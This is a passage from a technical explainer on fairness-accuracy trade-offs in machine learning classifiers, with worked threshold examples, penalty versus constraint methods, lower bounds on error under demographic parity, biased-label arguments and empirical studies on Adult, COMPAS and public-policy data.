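Here a is the person's group, 0 or 1, and π_a is that group's share of the population. Group 1 is the one with the higher approval rate at λ = 0. The factor 2a − 1 is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0, so a positive weight raises the threshold for group 1 and lowers it for group 0.

The formula comes from weighing up one decision in a population of N people. Rejecting someone with label probability η causes η mistakes on average, and approving them causes 1 − η. Approval therefore changes the error rate by (1 − 2η)/N. If the person belongs to group 1, which has π_1·N members, approval also raises that group's approval rate, and with it the gap, by 1/(π_1·N). Approval lowers the total when

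(1 − 2η)/N + λ/(π_1·N) < 0

which rearranges to η > 1/2 + λ/(2π_1). In group 0 approval narrows the gap, so the sign of the second term changes.

The threshold moves further for the smaller group, because one decision changes a small group's approval rate more than a large group's. In the Adult dataset, where 67.3% of the people are men, a weight of 0.1 would put the threshold at 0.574 for men and 0.347 for women.

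The rule is older than the 2026 paper. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban derived it in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which describes the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) has the same formula. One corollary in the *Bayes-Optimal* paper prints the shift without the 2 in the denominator, so a weight read from that version is half the exchange rate.

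In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) considered every possible rule that turns a record into a decision and found that the Pareto front consists of group-specific thresholds on the label probability. The front depends on the population, the decision-maker's gain from each outcome and the chosen fairness measure. An encoder followed by a classifier is also such a rule, so a fair representation learner can reach this front but cannot pass it. Demographic parity requires only a minimum label probability for each group, but for some other fairness measures the best rule can also set a maximum, so that it selects people with lower label probabilities over people with higher ones.

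Many encoders do not receive the group as an input. The same weighing-up still applies, with the person's group replaced by its probability given the record. Approving someone who belongs to group 1 with probability q changes the signed gap in proportion to q/π_1 − (1 − q)/π_0, so the threshold becomes

1/2 + (λ/2) × (q/π_1 − (1 − q)/π_0)

Suppose the groups are equally large and λ is 0.1. A person whose record fits both groups equally well faces the ordinary threshold of 0.5. Someone whose record gives an 80% probability of belonging to group 1 faces a threshold of 0.56, compared with 0.60 for a known member. Occupation and working hours can thus shift the threshold even when the data has no sex column. Wilms and Heitz present a trained model that applies different thresholds to the two groups without access to the protected attribute.

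### Two groups worked in full

Suppose two groups are of equal size. The label probabilities are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group 1, and between 0 and 0.8 in group 0. The base rates are the averages, 0.6 and 0.4. Since each group's share is one half, the thresholds are 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ.

The approval rate is the part of each range above the threshold, divided by the length of the range:

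- group 1: (1 − 0.5 − λ)/0.8 = 0.625 − 1.25λ
- group 0: (0.8 − 0.5 + λ)/0.8 = 0.375 + 1.25λ

Subtracting gives a gap of 0.25 − 2.5λ. With no penalty the gap is therefore 0.25, wider than the 0.20 between the base rates.

For the error, start at λ = 0. In group 1, the classifier rejects people with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.5 and is wrong about a fraction η of them. It approves people from 0.5 to 1 and is wrong about a fraction 1 − η. Adding these up over the range gives (0.105 + 0.125)/0.8 = 0.2875. Group 0 is the mirror image and has the same error rate. Raising group 1's threshold by λ turns away people with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.5 + λ, and each rejection adds 2η − 1 mistakes on average. Over that strip the additions come to λ²/0.8 = 1.25λ², and lowering group 0's threshold adds the same amount there. The error rate is

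error = 0.2875 + 1.25λ²

| λ | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 0 | Gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.250 | 28.75% |
| 0.025 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 59.4% | 40.6% | 0.188 | 28.83% |
| 0.05 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 0.125 | 29.06% |
| 0.075 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 53.1% | 46.9% | 0.063 | 29.45% |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 30.00% |

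When λ rises by a small amount, the error rises by 2.5λ times that amount and the gap falls by 2.5 times the amount. The change in error divided by the change in the gap is therefore −λ, which matches the predicted slope.

Closing the demographic parity gap raises the error rate by 1.25 percentage points. The first half of the reduction adds 0.31 points and the second half adds 0.94, three times as much. The people whose decisions change first have label probabilities close to 0.5, where a classifier is nearly guessing. Closing the rest of the gap means rejecting people in group 1 with probabilities near 0.6 and approving people in group 0 with probabilities near 0.4. With 5,000 people in each group, parity removes 625 approvals from group 1 and adds 625 to group 0. These 1,250 changes produce 125 more mistakes overall, because many of the decisions they replace were also wrong.

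In general, and not only in this example, each further reduction in the gap adds at least as much error as the equal reduction before it. Zeng and colleagues prove this by showing that the lowest possible error is a convex function of the permitted gap. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) had already shown convexity for a family of measures that weight the two kinds of mistake differently, but it notes that the proof does not cover the ratio of two approval rates. A lottery shows why the curve is convex. If half the people, chosen at random, are judged by the unpenalised classifier and the rest by the parity classifier, the gap is 0.125 and the error is 29.375%. The best classifier at that gap must do at least as well, and here its error is 29.06%.

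### The same weight on different penalties

The exchange rate of 0.1 is specific to one penalty. Suppose a designer weights three penalties in the example: the absolute gap, the signed gap (group 1's approval rate minus group 0's) and the squared gap.

| Weight | Signed gap left by a penalty on the absolute gap | By a penalty on the signed gap | By a penalty on the squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
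| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.250 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 | 0.005 |

A penalty on the absolute gap reaches parity at a weight of 0.1. Every higher weight gives the same classifier, because going further and favouring group 0 would increase the error rate and bring the penalty back. At parity, then, the weight no longer equals the slope of the trade-off. A weight of 10 shows only that the designer would have accepted a much larger increase in error than was needed to remove the last unit of the gap.

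A penalty on the signed gap keeps falling past parity, so the program keeps shifting approvals from group 1 to group 0 as the weight rises. At a weight of 0.2, the approval rates have swapped to 37.5% in group 1 and 62.5% in group 0, and the error is 33.75%. At 0.5, the classifier rejects all of group 1, approves all of group 0 and misclassifies 60% of people. The threshold formula minimises error plus λ times the signed gap, so anyone using it must stop raising λ at parity.

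The squared penalty never closes the gap. Written in terms of the gap G, the lowest error in the example is 0.2875 + 0.2(0.25 − G)². Adding μG² and setting the derivative to zero gives

G = 0.05 / (0.2 + μ)

which stays above zero for every finite μ. The price that the program pays per unit of gap is 2μG, the slope of the squared penalty, and it depends on how much gap is left. At μ = 1 this price is 0.083, so a reader who took μ itself for the exchange rate would be wrong by a factor of twelve.

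The meaning of a given λ depends on the scale of the penalty. Measuring the gap in percentage points instead of fractions makes it 100 times as large, so λ must be divided by 100 to leave the classifier unchanged. Replacing the error rate with log-loss also changes the trade-off that λ sets, but no fixed factor can correct for it. If a network raises the probability it gives to a correct label from 0.6 to 0.9, the log-loss for that person drops from 0.51 to 0.11 while the error rate stays the same. With exact minimisation, λ would still be the slope of a front, but the front would relate log-loss to an adversary's success or a kernel distance, instead of error rate to the demographic parity gap.

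Sharma and colleagues prove that for demographic parity, with group-aware classifiers, weights up to the larger group's population share are enough to trace the whole front between error and gap. For the Adult dataset, that limit is 0.673. If the weights of 1, 5 and 50 that Zhao and Gordon put on their adversary multiplied the absolute gap, and training minimised the total exactly, all three would give exact parity. The weights can't be read this way because they multiply the gradient of an adversary's log-loss rather than the gap itself.

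Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a penalty coefficient "has no meaning on its own" for much the same reasons. The coefficient weighs quantities that may have different units, its effect is often nonlinear, and a value that suits one network or task may fail on another.

### Limits instead of weights

A designer can instead set the largest acceptable gap and minimize the error within that limit. In the example, a limit of 0.05 leads to thresholds of 0.58 and 0.42 and an error of 29.55%. Setting λ = 0.08 gives the same classifier. This matching weight is called the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, and it measures how quickly the error would fall if the designer relaxed the limit.

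For convex problems, Ramirez and colleagues show that a penalty with the right coefficient gives the same solution as the constrained problem, but that coefficient is rarely known beforehand. Calculating 0.08 required the full distribution of label probabilities in both groups.

The search takes little compute if it only moves thresholds. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) describe a post-processing method in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* that trains the score once and then looks for the smallest shift that meets the limit. The gap never rises as the shift grows, so the method can find this shift by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. They write the rule for logits, the unbounded scores ln(η/(1 − η)) that networks usually compute before turning them into probabilities. In the example at parity, the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 become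 +0.405 and −0.405.

When the weight acts during training, each guess at its value takes a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues give an example unrelated to fairness, in which at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. A search that repeatedly halved the range of possible coefficients took seven runs.

Their alternative adjusts the weight while the model trains:

new λ = λ + step × (gap − limit), or 0 if that is negative

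The weight rises while the gap exceeds the limit and falls when the gap is below it. The following example uses a limit of 0.05, a step of 0.2 and a classifier that adapts fully after each change.

| Update | λ | Gap | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 |

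The excess halves each time, and λ approaches 0.08 without anyone having calculated that value. The step size still has to be chosen with some care, because with a step of 1 and the signed gap, λ would alternate between 0 and 0.2 forever. But a step size may be easier to choose than a coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues tested a task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of the coefficients in their sweep met this requirement, but the updated multiplier met it with step sizes spanning several orders of magnitude.

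They also argue that fixed penalties weaken accountability. If a team lowers a coefficient, the change can look like routine tuning even though it permits a larger gap, whereas raising a stated limit from 0.02 to 0.05 is a visible decision that others can contest. Their criticism does not apply to classical penalty methods, which penalize only the excess over a limit. In the example, penalizing only the excess over 0.05 leaves a gap of exactly 0.05 at any weight above 0.08, so the weight no longer needs fine-tuning.

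Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019) had already used limits in fair representation learning in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*. They measure what a representation reveals by its mutual information with the sensitive attribute, which is how much seeing the representation reduces uncertainty about the attribute on average. It is zero only if the two are independent. They want the representation to keep as much information about the input as possible, beyond what the attribute already gives, while its mutual information with the attribute stays below a limit ε.

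Neither quantity is easy to compute, so training uses substitutes. A decoder's success at rebuilding the input gives a lower bound on the useful information. For the limit, Song and colleagues offer two choices:

- C₁ measures how much the encoder's output varies with the input and the attribute together. It is a guaranteed upper bound on what the representation reveals about the attribute, but it also restricts the useful information.
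- C₂ comes from an adversary that predicts the attribute. It is less restrictive, but it is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if the adversary is the best possible.

With L_r for the reconstruction loss, the objective is

L_r + λ₁(C₁ − ε₁) + λ₂(C₂ − ε₂)

Gradient descent updates the encoder and decoder to lower the objective, while gradient ascent updates the adversary and both multipliers to raise it. If the multipliers are fixed, the limits ε₁ and ε₂ only add a constant to the objective and don't affect the result. Song and colleagues use this to describe four earlier methods, without their label-prediction terms, as approximate versions of their own objective with fixed multipliers.

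| Method | λ₁ | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Zemel and colleagues | 0 | A_z/A_x |
| Edwards and Storkey | 0 | β/α |
| Madras and colleagues | 0 | γ/β |
| Louizos and colleagues | 1 | β |

The published table gives α/β for Edwards and Storkey, but β is their fairness weight, so the ratio should be β/α. All these multipliers weight fairness against reconstruction. The prototype method therefore has two relative fairness weights, A_z/A_x against reconstruction and A_z/A_y against prediction, and changing A_x alters only the first.

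Song and colleagues compared fixed multipliers with updated ones at four settings of the limit. They ran a grid of 25 configurations for the fixed multipliers and trained one model per setting for the updated ones. The models with updated multipliers kept more information about the input. In another test, on Adult, they set limits of 0.1 on three notions of fairness at once and doubled each fixed multiplier from 0.1 until the model met its limit. The multipliers ended at 1.6, and the search took about twelve times as much computation as the updating method.

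They say there is "no interpretable relationship" between a multiplier and a limit on unfairness. Given the threshold theory, that is a little too strong. In the example, the relationship is gap = 0.25 − 2.5λ, though the values 0.25 and 2.5 are specific to that population.

Limits on mutual information also have to be converted into demographic parity gaps to show how strict they are. A limit of 0.1, measured with natural logarithms, is looser than it sounds. On Adult, decisions that copy every recorded income label have a gap of 0.197 but share only about 0.025 units of information with sex. If two groups are equally large, a limit of 0.1 would permit a gap of 0.44, because decisions that approve 72% of one group and 28% of the other share about 0.1 units with group membership. In *Controllable Fairness in Machine Learning*, a blog post about the same work, the Ermon Group acknowledges as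 a major limitation that ε restricts an approximation of unfairness and does not yet give formal guarantees about later decisions.

### Models that no weight selects

Some good compromises do not minimise a weighted sum at any weight. Suppose a team has trained three models and wants to choose the one that minimises error plus λ times the gap.

| Model | Error | Gap | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.12 | Total at λ = 0.2 |
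|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.160 | 0.19 | 0.1695 | 0.1828 | 0.1980 |
| Middle | 0.175 | 0.10 | 0.1800 | 0.1870 | 0.1950 |
| Fair | 0.180 | 0.02 | 0.1810 | 0.1824 | 0.1840 |

Neither of the other models beats the middle one on both error and gap, so it is on the Pareto front of these three. Its total is lower than the accurate model's only when λ is above 0.167, and lower than the fair model's only when λ is below 0.0625, so no λ gives it the lowest total. As λ rises past about 0.118, the model with the lowest total changes from the accurate one directly to the fair one.

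On a graph, the middle model lies above the straight line between the other two, so a lottery between those two can beat it. Using the accurate model for 47% of people, chosen at random, and the fair model for the rest gives a gap of at most 0.10 and an error of 17.1%, compared with 17.5% for the middle model. Missing the middle model is therefore a loss only if the decision-maker rules out lotteries, as a bank might to avoid giving identical applicants different answers.

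Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that almost all methods that add a fairness term during training have this limitation. They replace the sum with a maximum, a method called Chebyshev scalarization. Each objective is first rescaled so that 0 is the best value found and 1 the worst. Training then minimises

max{(1 − w) × rescaled error, w × rescaled gap}

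where w is a weight between 0 and 1. A model with one very bad value scores badly here however good its other value is, so compromises do better than under a sum. In the example the accurate model has rescaled values of 0 and 1, the middle model 0.75 and 0.47, and the fair model 1 and 0. At w = 0.5 their scores are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.5, and the middle model wins. It wins for every w between 0.43 and 0.68.

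In principle, the Chebyshev method can find every point on the Pareto front, whatever its shape. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three Pareto-optimal policies. A weighted sum of two fairness measures misses the one with the highest value to the decision-maker, while a version of the Chebyshev method finds all three.

The experimental evidence is weaker. Wei and Niethammer trained networks on 100 random splits of Adult at 15 weights each, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and kept the models that no other model beat. The better of their two variants produced 44 such models, compared with 13 for an adversarial method that used a weighted sum. This comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing the sum with a maximum, because the methods also used different fairness penalties and the count used the same kind of causal fairness measure that their own method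 was trained on. Many of their weights produced nearly identical networks, and many of the networks were worse than another on both objectives. They attribute this mainly to imperfect training, although the method can also return a model that matches another on one objective and is worse on the other.

Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which minimizing the weighted sum can reach only the two ends of the trade-off curve. The loss is cos(x) and the quantity under a limit is sin(x), for x between 0 and π/2, so the attainable pairs form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. With a limit of 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, where the loss is 0.87. Any coefficient on sin(x) below 1, including the correct Lagrange multiplier of 0.58, gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit. Any coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, which meets the limit but has a higher loss than necessary.

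Updating the multiplier during training can fix this, but the simple update rule may not be enough. Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer at every limit they tested by adding strong damping to the updates. Song and colleagues prove an exact match between their limits and multipliers when training can choose any probability distributions. A network's parameters restrict that choice, so for networks they rely on experiments.

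### When every point has a weight

Sharma and colleagues prove that every classifier on the Pareto front minimises error plus λ times the signed gap for some λ. The proof uses the convexity of the front. Every point on a convex curve has a straight line through it that the curve never drops below, and the slope of that line determines λ.

The theorem is consistent with the three-model example because it allows a much larger choice of models. It covers all classifiers that may use the group, including every pair of thresholds between those of the accurate and the fair model. Its fairness measure must be linear, meaning each decision contributes a fixed amount to it, as in the signed parity gap. The theorem also assumes that label probabilities vary continuously, so no sizeable set of people shares exactly the same probability.

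Real records often break the continuity assumption. Suppose that 20% of group 1 have identical records and a label probability of 0.55. With two equal groups, group 1's threshold reaches 0.55 at λ = 0.05, and its approval rate drops by 20 percentage points at once. Zeng and colleagues show that the best classifier may then have to randomise, approving some of these people by lot and rejecting the rest. Every such lottery gives the same total at λ = 0.05, so the weight does not determine the gap within that 20-point range, and the designer has to set a limit on the gap as well.

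A neural network trained with log-loss and an adversary is further from meeting the theorem's conditions. It can represent only some classifiers, it minimises substitutes for the error and the gap, and its training may stop before reaching the minimum. Its trade-off curve can therefore have points that no weight selects, even when the best possible curve for the same population has no such points.

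## When parity must cost accuracy

If the base rates of two groups differ, no fairness weight can bring both the parity gap and the error rate to zero. The argument has three premises:

1. The classifier makes positive decisions at the same rate in both groups.
2. Positive labels are more common in one group than in the other.
3. The recorded labels are the right target, so any decision that differs from them is a mistake.

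The first two premises imply that some decisions differ from the labels, and simple arithmetic gives the minimum number of such decisions. The third premise is a judgement about the data, and much of the disagreement over whether fairness reduces accuracy is about that judgement.

### A floor under the joint error

Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates of the two groups, r₀ and r₁ their rates of positive decisions, and e₀ and e₁ their error rates. Zhao and Gordon proved that under exact demographic parity

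e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

so the joint error is at least the difference in base rates. The proof has two steps.

The first step is to bound the error rate within one group. Rejecting someone with a positive label lowers the number of approvals by one relative to the number of positive labels, and approving someone with a negative label raises it by one. The difference p − r is therefore the share of wrong rejections minus the share of wrong approvals, while the error rate e is the sum of the two shares. Their difference can't be larger than their sum, so |p − r| ≤ e. If 31% of men have positive labels and only 20% get positive decisions, at least 11% of men get a wrong decision.

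The second step is the triangle inequality, by which a detour between two numbers is never shorter than the direct route:

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − r₀| + |r₀ − r₁| + |r₁ − p₁|

Under parity, the middle term is zero. By the first step, the other two terms are at most e₀ and e₁, which completes the proof.

On Adult, any classifier with exact parity has a joint error (the sum of its error rates among men and among women) of at least 0.197, so at least one of the two rates is 9.85% or higher. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so the bound applies equally to a fair representation learner, a pair of thresholds and a lottery.

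If parity holds only approximately, the middle term stays in the sum:

joint error ≥ difference in base rates − parity gap

At a gap of 0.05, the floor on Adult falls to 0.147. It reaches zero at a gap of 0.197, which is the gap a perfect predictor would have.

The formula also applies to representations if we replace the gap with the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, which caps every vendor's gap. If an impartial party reduces this distance to 0.05 on Adult, every vendor who predicts income from that representation will have a joint error of at least 0.147. The certificate of 0.22 for normalizing flows is above 0.197, so it implies no minimum joint error. Zhao and Gordon derive similar bounds from two other distances, but the total variation version is the strongest when the groups' representations coincide.

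No general bound based on the base rates alone can be higher. Suppose every man has a positive label and no woman does, so the base rates differ by 1. A classifier that approves everybody satisfies parity, but it classifies all the men correctly and all the women incorrectly, so its joint error is exactly 1. Approving a random 30% of each group gives error rates of 70% for men and 30% for women, which also add up to 1.

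A classifier that can see the labels can also reach the floor exactly at less extreme base rates. On Adult, this hypothetical classifier could approve everyone with a positive label, plus enough other women to raise women's approval rate to 31.0%. It would make no mistakes among men and err on 19.7% of women. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) calls the best curve available to such a classifier the label-space trade-off, because it depends only on the labels and the groups. The paper's data-space trade-off is the best curve a learner can reach from the features it has. Better features can bring the data-space curve closer to the label-space curve, but not past it.

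### Joint error, overall error and added error

The theorem sets a minimum for the sum of the group error rates, which can be large while the overall error rate is small. The imaginary classifier that approves extra women has an overall error of 6.4%, because women are 32.7% of the people in Adult. If it instead rejected enough men to match the women's rate, the sum would still be 0.197, but the overall error would be 13.3%. The overall error at parity is at least the smaller group's share of the population times the difference in base rates. If women were 1% of the data, this minimum would be 0.2%, and a team that monitored only the overall error could overlook a high error rate among women.

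A bound on the overall error does exist for classifiers that satisfy equalized odds. With equal true and false positive rates, a group with base rate p has an approval rate of

false positive rate + p × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The parity gap is therefore the difference in base rates times the distance between the true and false positive rates. Narrowing the gap means bringing these two rates closer together, which makes the decisions less informative about the label. From this, *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives

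error rate ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − parity gap / difference in base rates)

where p is now the base rate of the whole population. On Adult, a classifier with equalized odds and a gap of 0.10 must be wrong about at least 12.1% of people. At a gap of 0.05 the minimum is 18.3%, and at zero it is 24.6%, the error rate of always predicting "no".

Zhao and Gordon's floor is only a necessary condition. A small joint error requires some parity gap, but a classifier can have both a large gap and a large error. The floor is also a lower bound on the total error, not on the increase that parity causes. In the earlier example with base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the floor is 0.20, but the joint error is 0.575 for the most accurate classifier and 0.60 at parity. Both are far above the floor, so it does not explain the rise. On Adult, Zhao and Gordon's network had a joint error of 0.275 without any fairness penalty,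 which was already above the floor.

Parity adds no error if the most accurate classifier already approves each group at the same rate. Otherwise, equalising the rates means changing decisions that were more likely right than wrong. Two cases with groups of equal size show that the base rates alone do not determine whether parity adds error.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities in group 0 | 0.2 for everyone | 0.4 for everyone |
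| Label probabilities in group 1 | 0.4 for everyone | 0.8 for half, 0 for half |
| Base rates | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Gap of the most accurate classifier | 0 | 0.5 |
| Its error rate | 30% | 25% |
| Lowest error rate at parity | 30% | 30% |

In the first case, the base rates differ, but the most accurate classifier rejects everybody, so requiring parity adds no error. In the second, the base rates are equal and the theorem's lower bound is zero, yet parity adds five percentage points to the error rate. The most accurate classifier approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 0. Equalising the approval rates with the least added error means approving half of group 0, although each person approved there has only a 40% chance of a positive label.

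### When the recorded labels are biased

A label can record someone's judgement, such as a past hiring decision, and that person may have favoured one group. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and 40 in each group are qualified. The records label all 40 of these people in group A as qualified, but only 20 of the 40 in group B.

| Classifier | Approved in A and B | Gap | Error on the records | True error |
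|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 40 and 20 | 0.20 | 0% | 10% |
| Approves every qualified person | 40 and 40 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Adds 20 unqualified people from B to the recorded ones | 40 and 40 | 0 | 10% | 20% |

The theorem holds here, since parity requires a joint error of at least 0.20 when measured against the records. When measured against the truth, the base rates are equal and the lower bound is zero. But the second and third classifiers are indistinguishable on the records, and the third is less accurate against the truth than simply copying the records. True accuracy can improve under parity, but whether it does depends on whether the features help the learner identify the 20 people whom the records overlooked.

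Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this with data for which they knew both the true and the biased labels. In one experiment, they generated the data from a probability model in which the true labels and the features were independent of the group, then altered the labels in a way that depended on the group. In another, they used COMPAS, a data set on whether defendants in a Florida county reoffended within two years. They treated its recorded labels as true, removed records until both groups had the same base rate, and then added bias to the labels.

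The experiment compared an ordinary classifier with three fair ones, all trained on the biased labels. Two of the fair ones penalised the squared difference between the groups' average scores, one computing it on the training data and the other on separate unlabelled data. The third reweighted the training examples. The accuracy measure was F1, which accounts for both missed positives and false alarms, averaged over ten runs.

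The fairer classifiers sometimes had lower F1 than the ordinary classifier when scored on the biased labels, as in most of the literature. They beat it when scored on the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias. In a sweep on COMPAS with the bias parameter at 0.25, the same classifiers produced a falling curve on the biased labels and a rising curve on the true labels.

These results depend on the true base rates being equal. When Wick and colleagues kept the original base rates of COMPAS, which differ, fairness lowered true accuracy when the added bias was small and raised it only when the bias was large enough. When selection bias left fewer positive examples from the protected group in the training data, the two fair methods that relied on that data overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. Only the method that used unlabelled data stayed close to parity, and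 that data was free of selection bias by construction. *How to be fair?* (2024) accepts that the experiments show what Wick and colleagues claim but stresses this weakness of the other fair methods.

The features can also be biased. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) assume that the labels are correct but the features are noisier for the disadvantaged group. Their fairness measure is equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates. In their example, half of each group is qualified, and exam scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people in both groups average 4. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified people less well in the disadvantaged group.

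Each group's most accurate pass mark is halfway between its averages, at 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group (the paper mistakenly prints 1.5 for the latter). The advantaged group's error rate is then 2.3%. Dutta and colleagues use Chernoff information, which approximates how well the best classifier can separate two distributions, but the exact error rates for the disadvantaged group are easy to calculate.

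| Disadvantaged group | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Pass mark 2, equal opportunity | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Pass mark 2, unqualified people average 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Equal opportunity adds 2.4 percentage points of error on the observed scores. The last row uses "ideal" scores, which separate this group just as well as the other, and on these the same pass mark is both fair and the most accurate. Dutta and colleagues prove that such ideal distributions always exist in their setting, but several distributions meet the conditions, and the proof is no evidence that any of them describes the real population. They suggest choosing the one closest to the observed data.

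In this example, whether fairness reduces accuracy also depends on the fairness measure. At the most accurate pass marks, exactly half of each group passes, so demographic parity holds with no loss of accuracy. Lowering the disadvantaged group's mark to 2 equalises the true positive rates but creates a parity gap of 0.068 in that group's favour.

Their more practical result is that a new feature helps to separate the qualified from the unqualified in a group whenever it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. In their example, they add a second score that averages 1 for unqualified members of the disadvantaged group and 2 for qualified members. The group's lowest possible error falls from 6.7% to 5.7%, and its error under equal opportunity falls from 9.1% to 7.3%. Equal opportunity therefore adds 1.6 points of error instead of 2.4. This improvement does not depend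 on any claim about an ideal world.

### Who can check the true label

Wick and colleagues simulated the data in *Unlocking Fairness* because nobody had the true labels for real data. In the reviews that the NeurIPS 2019 conference published with the paper, one reviewer objected that all the experiments used synthetic data and called the assumption of fair unlabelled data a critical limitation. Another argued that the field already distinguished learning from fair and correct labels, where a perfect classifier is also fair, from learning from biased labels, where fairness conflicts only with accuracy on those labels. After the authors replied, this reviewer conceded that the confusion about label bias might be more common than they had thought.

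In a third situation, the labels are correct and the base rates still differ. The incomes in Adult are probably close to this. Some people may have misreported their income, but most of the difference between men and women presumably reflects what they earned in 1994. Even if one objects to that difference, a classifier that predicts high income at equal rates for men and women would be wrong about some people's actual incomes, and the theorem applies in full to true accuracy.

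Wick and colleagues leave it to practitioners to judge which situation they are in, but practitioners often can't tell from the data. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) notes that the true outcome often cannot be measured directly, so learners use a proxy, and that many labels exist only for people who received a positive decision. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

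Methods that correct the labels have the same problem. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that an unbiased labelling exists and that the recorded labels differ from it in a particular way. These assumptions give a formula for reweighting the training examples so that any standard learner can use them. The method did better than earlier ones on standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks have only the recorded labels, so they cannot be used to check whether the corrected labels are closer to the truth.

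A designer who reports error on the recorded labels is also making an assumption, and so takes a position on the third premise even without mentioning it. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, observe that researchers spell out their mathematical assumptions but pay less attention to the normative ones, including the assumption that accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed.

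In a few cases, a better label becomes available later. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a data set of 856 students that included both people's guesses of their school outcomes and the actual outcomes. They trained several fairness methods on the guesses at a range of strengths, with five random splits of the data. As fairness rose, accuracy on the guesses fell, while accuracy on the actual outcomes rose. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual outcomes.

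This is the best evidence here for the biased-label argument because the researchers did not create the bias themselves, but it comes from one small data set. Defrance and colleagues say that data with two sets of labels are rare, and that the actual outcomes probably contain some bias too. The finding applies most directly when a model learns from human judgements and someone can later observe the actual outcomes. It gives less guidance for a label such as income, which already records the outcome.

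### Studies that found little or no cost

Even with the recorded labels as the target, the cost of fairness may be too small to matter. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places:

- mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, to 500 people at risk of returning to jail
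- safety inspections of apartment buildings and similar properties in San Jose, California
- support for the 10,000 students most at risk of dropping out in San Salvador
- help for 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their crowdfunding goal

Rodolfa and colleagues studied four problems, three from work with government agencies and one using public data. They measured fairness by recall, the share of people in need whom the programme reaches, and accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that were truly in need. Their models initially had large disparities in recall, ranging from 50% (higher for white people) in the jail programme to 250% in the dropout programme. They then chose a separate score threshold for each group to equalise recall while keeping the total number selected the same. They set the thresholds on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one.

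In all four programmes, equalising recall changed average precision by less than one percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). In one test on the jail data, the mean change over all models was −0.0006. Some programmes had few test periods, so the lack of significance is weak evidence by itself, and the small size of the changes is more convincing.

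The result is consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theorem, which is about approval rates and error rates. The error rate would also have changed little here. In San Salvador, a drop of one point in precision would leave 100 more future dropouts off the list and without help. Each of them adds two mistakes, the missed dropout and a selected student who would have stayed in school. Among about 300,000 students, these 200 mistakes would raise the error rate by only 0.07 percentage points.

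Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small loss of accuracy, but did not test them. The first is that when a programme has few places, the
threshold for selection is high, and people just below it are nearly as likely to be in need as those just above. Replacing someone with a 50% chance of being in need by someone with a 48% chance loses 0.02 correct selections on average. The second is that the models may have predicted about equally well for each group. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses in programmes with more places, or where the features are much less informative about one group. A lender that approves most applicants might therefore lose more accuracy.

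Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, looked for fairness gains that didn't reduce accuracy on four benchmark data sets, including Adult and COMPAS. They tuned the fairness weight together with network size, learning rate and other settings, then selected the fairest model that was at least as accurate on validation data as the best ordinary network. On the COMPAS validation data, many models were at least that accurate. Tuning only the fairness weight and keeping the ordinary network's other settings worked less well.

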